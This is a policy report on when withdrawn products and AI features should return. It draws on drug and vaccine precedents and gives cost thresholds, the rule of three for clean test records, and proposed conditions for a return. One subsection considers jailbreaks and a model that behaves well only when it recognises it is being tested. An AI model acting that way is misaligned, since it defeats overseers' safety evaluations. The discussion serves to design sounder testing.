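Alosetron, sold as Lotronex, treats irritable bowel syndrome when the main symptom is diarrhoea. The FDA approved it in February 2000. By the time Glaxo Wellcome withdrew it that November, there were at least 49 cases of ischaemic colitis, which is bowel damage from poor blood flow, and 21 of serious complications from constipation. Some of the patients had died. The FDA had offered to let Glaxo keep selling the drug under restrictions, but the company declined.

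CBS News reported that patients then lobbied both the company and the agency, some pleading that nothing else had ever relieved their misery. The drug returned in June 2002 for women with severe symptoms whom ordinary treatments had failed. This was a small group, since fewer than 5 per cent of cases of the syndrome are considered severe, according to *Bowel drug to go back on market*.

The safety record had meanwhile worsened. By March 2002 the FDA had received 84 reports of colitis and 113 of serious constipation, with two deaths in each group. Because the drug had been off sale for 16 months, most of the additional reports probably concerned people who had taken it earlier. Reports about earlier use of an AI feature may also keep arriving after it is suspended, so counting them is a poor way to judge whether a repair is working.

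Public Citizen's *Allowing Lotronex Back on the Market Will Endanger Patients* objected to the drug's new, lower starting dose. It argued that the company lacked proper evidence that the dose worked, and noted that 12 per cent of the first 70 patients with colitis had been taking that amount. Another weakness of the restrictions was that doctors could join the prescribing programme merely by declaring that they were qualified.

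Few patients took alosetron after it came back. The United States dropped the enrolment requirement in 2023 because later studies had found the drug safer than expected, according to *A Review of Pharmacologic and Non-Pharmacologic Therapies*. The restrictions may have been unnecessary for much of the 21 years they were in place, but a good record among carefully chosen patients doesn't show that the drug would have been safe for everyone who took it in 2000.

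### The Johnson & Johnson vaccine

On 13 April 2021, US health agencies recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine after six recipients developed a rare combination of blood clots in the brain and a low platelet count. The pause lasted ten days.

MacNeil, Su and colleagues (2021), in *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*, set out the evidence for lifting it. By 21 April, reviewers had confirmed 15 cases of the clotting syndrome after 7.98 million doses, and three of the patients had died. Thirteen were women under 50, for whom the rate was 7 per million doses. The government's advisory committee compared these risks with the illness that the vaccine would prevent:

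| Per million doses | Women aged 18–49 | Women aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 hospital admissions prevented | 297 | 2,454 |
| COVID-19 deaths prevented | 6 | 394 |
| Clotting cases expected | 7 | 1 |

The benefits of resuming Johnson & Johnson vaccination clearly outweighed the risks for older women, but the balance was much closer for younger women. The comparison was with getting no Johnson & Johnson dose that month, although many younger women could have had a Pfizer or Moderna vaccine instead. The committee voted 10–4 to resume vaccination for all adults with a warning. The four dissenters wanted stronger language about the risk to women under 50.

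The risk from Johnson & Johnson's vaccine was about twice as high as it had looked in April. *CBER recommendation to revise the Emergency Use Authorization* (Farizo, Nair and Marks, 2022) reports 54 cases and eight deaths by the end of August 2021, or 3.8 cases per million doses. Doctors now knew what to look for and which treatment to avoid, but the share of cases that were fatal hadn't fallen. In December the government recommended the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines instead. In May 2022 the FDA limited Johnson & Johnson's vaccine to adults who couldn't have another vaccine or would otherwise refuse one. The FDA revoked the authorisation in June 2023 at the company's request, when there was no American demand left.

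Despite the later restriction, the decision to bring the vaccine back in April 2021 was sound for older people on the evidence then available. COVID-19 was spreading widely, and the single dose suited homeless and housebound people who were hard to reach twice. A year later, the other vaccines were easy to get. The committee could, however, have recommended other vaccines for younger women from the start.

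#### Whether the pause put people off

Critics had warned that pausing one vaccine would damage confidence in all of them. MacNeil and colleagues report that willingness to take the paused vaccine, Johnson & Johnson's, fell from 49 per cent before the pause to 19 per cent six days into it.

The effect on vaccination in general is less clear. *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome* (Salmon, Schuh and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 56,193 unvaccinated Americans. The share who were hesitant rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and 0.4 points a day during it, then levelled off. This is weak evidence either way, because hesitant people make up more of the unvaccinated as willing people get their doses. *Effect of the suspension of the J&J COVID-19 vaccine on vaccine hesitancy* (Hsieh, Rak and colleagues, 2022) avoided that problem by using a government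 survey of all adults. It found no significant change in the trend in hesitancy, but more worry about safety among people who were already hesitant.

*The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) gives a better comparison, between 19 countries that paused the vaccine in March 2021 and nine that didn't. Uptake of a first dose of any vaccine was about half a percentage point lower in the countries that paused, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

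*Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process* (Kohler, 2022), a Stanford undergraduate thesis, reaches the opposite conclusion. It estimates that the American pause led to 11 million fewer people being vaccinated by mid-June, and perhaps 500 additional deaths from COVID-19. The estimate depends on a model of how vaccination would have continued without the pause, when it was probably slowing anyway because the keenest people had already been vaccinated. But 11 million is only about 4 per cent of American adults, and the European study was too imprecise to rule out a loss of that size.

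The Absolutely Maybe blog post *So What Was the Impact of Those Covid Vax Safety Pauses?* reviews 12 studies and concludes that the pauses had little if any effect on overall vaccination but clearly hurt the paused vaccines. That seems the best reading. South Africa was an exception because it had no other vaccine to use, so it lost two weeks of vaccination. An AI company should therefore expect a suspended feature to lose some users permanently, and account for that loss. It has less reason to fear that people will abandon AI products in general.

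### Four grounds for a return

In these cases, developers brought features back for reasons that had little to do with fixing them. A developer can have four grounds for reinstating a feature, and each needs its own evidence.

| Ground | What the maker should show | What isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| The repair worked | The old version fails a realistic test that the new one passes | Every user has the update |
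| The alarm was false | What explains the reports, and that the harm is no more common with the feature than without it | No new reports while the feature is off |
| A narrower group accepts the risk | The risks and benefits for that group, informed consent, and limits that keep other people out | The group is small |
| The surroundings changed | The change has happened and makes the feature less harmful or more valuable | A rival sells something equally dangerous |

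A company that claims to have repaired its product has to prove that the repair works. Tesla delivered its Autopilot remedy to cars long before anyone could tell whether it prevented crashes.

It can be hard to show that an alarm was false. In March 2021 the European Medicines Agency said that clots were no more common among people who had received AstraZeneca's vaccine than in the general population, and most countries that had paused the vaccine soon resumed using it. But ordinary clots are common enough to hide an increase in a rare kind, and scientists later established that the vaccine could cause the same rare clotting syndrome as Johnson & Johnson's. By mid-April, 12 of the 28 countries in Jain and Lorgelly's study had begun restricting AstraZeneca's vaccine for younger people. A company investigating a report that its chatbot encourages suicide should likewise examine that particular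 behaviour, because the chatbot's average safety score could stay the same while the behaviour got worse.

The drugs natalizumab and alosetron returned because a smaller group of patients had more to gain and agreed to the risk. This justification is weaker for AI features that endanger other people, because a user who can accept the risk of bad advice still can't consent for a stranger whose photograph the feature alters. Even where users can consent, limits on access must be enforced, since a programme that admits anyone who claims to qualify warns people of the risk but does little to restrict access.

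The fourth ground worked against the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, whose risk became harder to justify as alternatives spread. For an AI model, circumstances can instead make a return safer. A model suspended in 2021 for finding the Log4Shell flaw would pose little extra danger today. One official wanted Fable 5 kept offline until the government had strengthened its own defences. That condition would have been reasonable if it had been defined, but nobody defined it.

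The maker should state its reason for bringing a feature back, because it is easy to promise one thing and deliver another. Apple said it had improved its news summaries, but the changes users could see were a warning and a choice about whether to use the summaries. Those measures are suitable when people knowingly accept a risk, and people can't judge a risk without knowing the error rate.

### Why demand is not enough

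Alosetron's patients had a good argument, since their suffering was evidence that the drug was worth more to them than regulators might have assumed. But their suffering didn't show how often the drug damaged the bowel, just as users' protests over GPT-4o gave OpenAI no new information about the model's safety.

The weight given to demand should depend on the size of the harm, so the company needs a threshold for restoring the feature as well as one for suspending it.

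### The return threshold

Suppose the feature is already off, the fault persists with probability q, and the company expects to know in T days whether it does. As before, H is the daily harm from a real fault, C is the daily value of the feature, and K is the one-off cost of switching it off.

Waiting costs C × T, because users go without the feature. Returning it now costs nothing if the repair worked. If it didn't, the feature does H × T of harm before the company finds out, and the company then has to pay K to switch it off again. Returning the feature is therefore the better choice when

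q × (H × T + K) < C × T

Dividing both sides by H × T + K, and then simplifying, gives the return threshold:

q < C / (H + K/T)

In the earlier example, H is $500,000, C is $20,000, K is $140,000 and T is seven days. The threshold for switching the feature back on is $20,000 divided by $520,000, or 3.8 per cent. The company should have switched the feature off when the probability of a fault rose above 8 per cent, but it shouldn't switch it back on until that probability has fallen below 3.8 per cent.

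The two thresholds differ because switching the feature off has a cost, K. If K were zero, both would be 4 per cent. Before a suspension, K is a reason to leave the feature running. Afterwards, the company has already incurred K, and would incur it again if the return failed. Between the two thresholds, the company does best to leave the feature as it is, whether on or off, which also stops it from being switched back and forth with every new report.

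| Time until the company knows | Suspend above | Return below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 32% | 3.1% |
| 7 days | 8% | 3.8% |
| 30 days | 4.9% | 4.0% |

The length of the investigation hardly affects when to bring a feature back, though it greatly affects when to suspend it. The feature's value to users matters more. If they value it twice as much as the company thought, the highest acceptable chance that the repair failed doubles to 7.7 per cent. If engineers still see a 20 per cent chance that the repair failed, the feature would have to be worth more than five times the original estimate to justify bringing it back.

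The bar is also stricter in practice because the company starts with more reason to suspect a fault. A new report about a feature that seems sound may have a 1 per cent chance of being right. Once engineers have confirmed a fault and attempted a repair, they might reasonably put the chance that the fault remains at 50 per cent. To lower that to 3.8 per cent, they need test results that are 25 times as likely if the repair worked as if it failed.

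### What a clean test record proves

Testers often report that a repaired feature has run without a single failure. How much this proves depends on how many failures they should have expected. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of the rule of three in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death could still have a death rate of up to about 3 per cent.

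The rule follows from the chance that a faulty feature passes every trial by luck. If each trial fails with probability r, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − r)^n, which is close to e^(−rn) when r is small. That chance falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3, so a feature with a failure rate above 3/n would produce a clean record less than one time in 20.

Suppose a chatbot gave a dangerous dose in 1 of every 10,000 sessions before its repair. After 30,000 clean sessions, the upper limit on the fault rate is 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000, so the test shows only that the fault is no more common than before. The company needs 300,000 clean sessions to show that the fault is at least ten times rarer.

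The smaller test has some value. If a repair could only work perfectly or not at all, and both were equally likely, about 32,000 clean sessions would reduce the probability that the fault remained to 3.8 per cent. But repairs often work partly. A repair that made the fault ten times rarer would pass a test of 30,000 sessions about three times in four, and a chatbot with a million daily sessions would still give ten dangerous doses a day.

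The upper limit can also make a company too cautious, because it is a pessimistic figure and the decision should depend on the expected rate. In the running example, a feature that still has its fault is worth keeping on only if the fault has become at least 25 times rarer, or 1 in 250,000. At that rate, the daily harm equals the feature's daily value of $20,000. To bring the 95 per cent upper limit down to that rate, the company would need 750,000 clean sessions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits in further calculations to be conservative may backfire.

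There is no neutral way to calculate an expected failure rate from zero failures. After n clean sessions, two standard starting assumptions give rates of about 1/n and 1/(2n), so the company would need 250,000 clean sessions under the first or 125,000 under the second. The paper recommends stating what is already known and including it in the calculation. A company that has found the faulty line of code can justify a shorter test than one that retrained its model without identifying the fault, provided it explains why.

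No practical test is long enough to show that a very rare fault has been fixed. Based on its estimate of how often its San Francisco crash might recur, Cruise would have needed to drive at least 30 million miles without a similar crash just to show that its repair had not made such crashes more frequent.

#### Attackers and models that recognise tests

The rule of three assumes that the test sessions resemble the ones the feature will face after it returns, but ordinary sessions don't resemble attacks. A model could go 300,000 sessions without a jailbreak because nobody tried one, and the failure rate would jump as soon as somebody found a prompt that worked.

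Repeating known attacks shows little about whether a repair will stop new ones. If a filter blocks the reported prompt 10,000 times, the company has still tested only one prompt. It learns more by paying skilled people to try to break the repaired model and recording how long they take, what access they had and whether they knew how the repair worked. "Five experts failed in 200 hours" is a weaker claim than "the model is secure", but outsiders can compare it with the effort a real attacker would make.

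Clean test results are also weaker evidence if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises 90 per cent of test sessions and always behaves well in them. Then only 30,000 of 300,000 clean sessions are evidence of its ordinary behaviour, which is barely enough to show that the fault is no worse. If it recognises every test, running more sessions won't help.

Testers can make tests more realistic by replaying real requests, with users' permission, and by hiding signs that the session is artificial. They can also examine the model's internal workings for signs that it has detected the test. These methods may fail, so the best evidence may come from closely monitoring real use by a small number of people.

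### Proposed conditions for return

The conditions below are this report's own proposal, and no company or regulator has adopted them as a set. They apply to a feature that its maker says it has repaired.

1. The maker states what caused the fault, or admits that it doesn't know.
2. The old version fails a test that the new version passes. The maker publishes both results and the number of trials.
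3. The maker checks that the repair hasn't created new faults, including refusals of harmless requests.
4. For severe or catastrophic faults, an outside tester whom the maker didn't choose repeats the test and tries to get round the repair.
5. The feature returns in stages, starting with a small share of users.
6. The maker sets a failure count in advance that switches the feature off again automatically.
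7. The maker sets a date for reviewing the evidence and any remaining restrictions.

A minor fault needs only the first three. A maker that can't state the cause should run a longer test, because it has less reason to expect the repair to hold in new situations.

The second condition matters most because a test that the old version also passes can't detect the fault. NHTSA compared the old and new versions of Tesla's software this way in its covered-camera test, and the new version did no better than the old.

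The conditions differ somewhat for the other grounds. If the alarm was false, an explanation of the original reports replaces the first two conditions, and the feature can return to everyone at once. If the maker wants users to accept a remaining risk, it should publish the failure rate and show that its limits on access keep other people out. If the surroundings have changed, someone other than the maker should confirm the change.

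#### How a staged return works

The chatbot with a million sessions a day had a fault that appeared once in 10,000 sessions. If the maker restores the feature for 1 per cent of users, those users will have 30,000 sessions in three days. An unrepaired fault would cause about three incidents in that time, compared with 300 if everyone had the feature.

The maker could set the automatic stop to trigger at the second incident. That would catch an unrepaired fault about 80 per cent of the time. If the repair had made the fault ten times rarer, the stop would trigger only about 4 per cent of the time. Three more days at 10 per cent of users would add 300,000 sessions. An unrepaired fault would cause about 30 incidents in those sessions and would be very unlikely to go unnoticed.

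A small first stage can make sense even when q is above the return threshold, because it produces evidence. At a 10 per cent chance of a persisting fault, releasing the feature to 1 per cent of users for three days would cause $1,500 of expected harm and provide $600 of benefit. The expected net loss of $900 is small compared with the $20,000 that each day of full suspension costs. This reasoning doesn't apply if the fault could kill someone. In that case, the first users should be informed volunteers or the maker's own staff.

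Staged release also helps little against jailbreaks, because one attacker among the first users can discover and publish a technique. When jailbreaks are the concern, the early stages should admit only vetted customers. Stages can also miss slow harms, as natalizumab's early record did, so the review date should depend on how long the harm takes to appear rather than on how soon the company would like to finish.

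Natalizumab also shows the value of an automatic stop. The main programme features that the FDA published in 2006 didn't include an infection rate at which sales would pause. A limit set near the original estimate of 1 in 1,000 would have forced a review when the rate passed it. The FDA might well have kept the drug on sale, since many patients had no good alternative, but it would have had to explain why a risk several times higher was still acceptable. Alosetron needed a review too, but because its restrictions may have lasted longer than necessary.

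Apple's news summaries would have failed the second condition, since Apple published no error rate for either version. Waymo did better when it returned its cars to freeways in June 2026, because it had stated a cause and described a repair. But if it had also agreed to take the cars off freeways at the third entry into a closed lane, they would have been gone before the eighth entry, and California might not have needed to ban them.

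### Whether strict conditions discourage early withdrawal

A company that expects a slow and difficult return has a reason not to suspend a feature in the first place. Suppose the investigation takes a week, but meeting the conditions for return keeps even a sound feature off for another three weeks. In the running example, those weeks would cost $420,000, and the suspension threshold under the formula would rise from 8 to about 18 per cent. Conditions meant to prevent a missed fault would then lead the company to leave some faulty features running that it would otherwise have suspended.

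A company that suspends a feature on weak evidence and finds nothing wrong has no repair to test, so it should be able to restore the feature as soon as it can explain the reports that led to the suspension. The long tests would then apply only to confirmed faults, which the company would have had to repair anyway.

A thorough review can also be quick. The American vaccine committee took ten days to examine the cases, compare risks and benefits by age and sex, and vote in public. It could move this quickly because monitoring systems were already collecting reports. An AI company can prepare similarly by writing its tests and choosing its failure limits before launch.

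If a company waits for an order before withdrawing a feature, regulators should set conditions for the feature's return that are at least as strict as those for a voluntary withdrawal. Otherwise they would reward companies for waiting. A company that privately knows its feature has a serious fault, and doubts that it can ever repair it, will resist suspension however fair the conditions are. Only a duty to disclose the fault, backed by the power to order a withdrawal, is likely to make such a company withdraw the feature.
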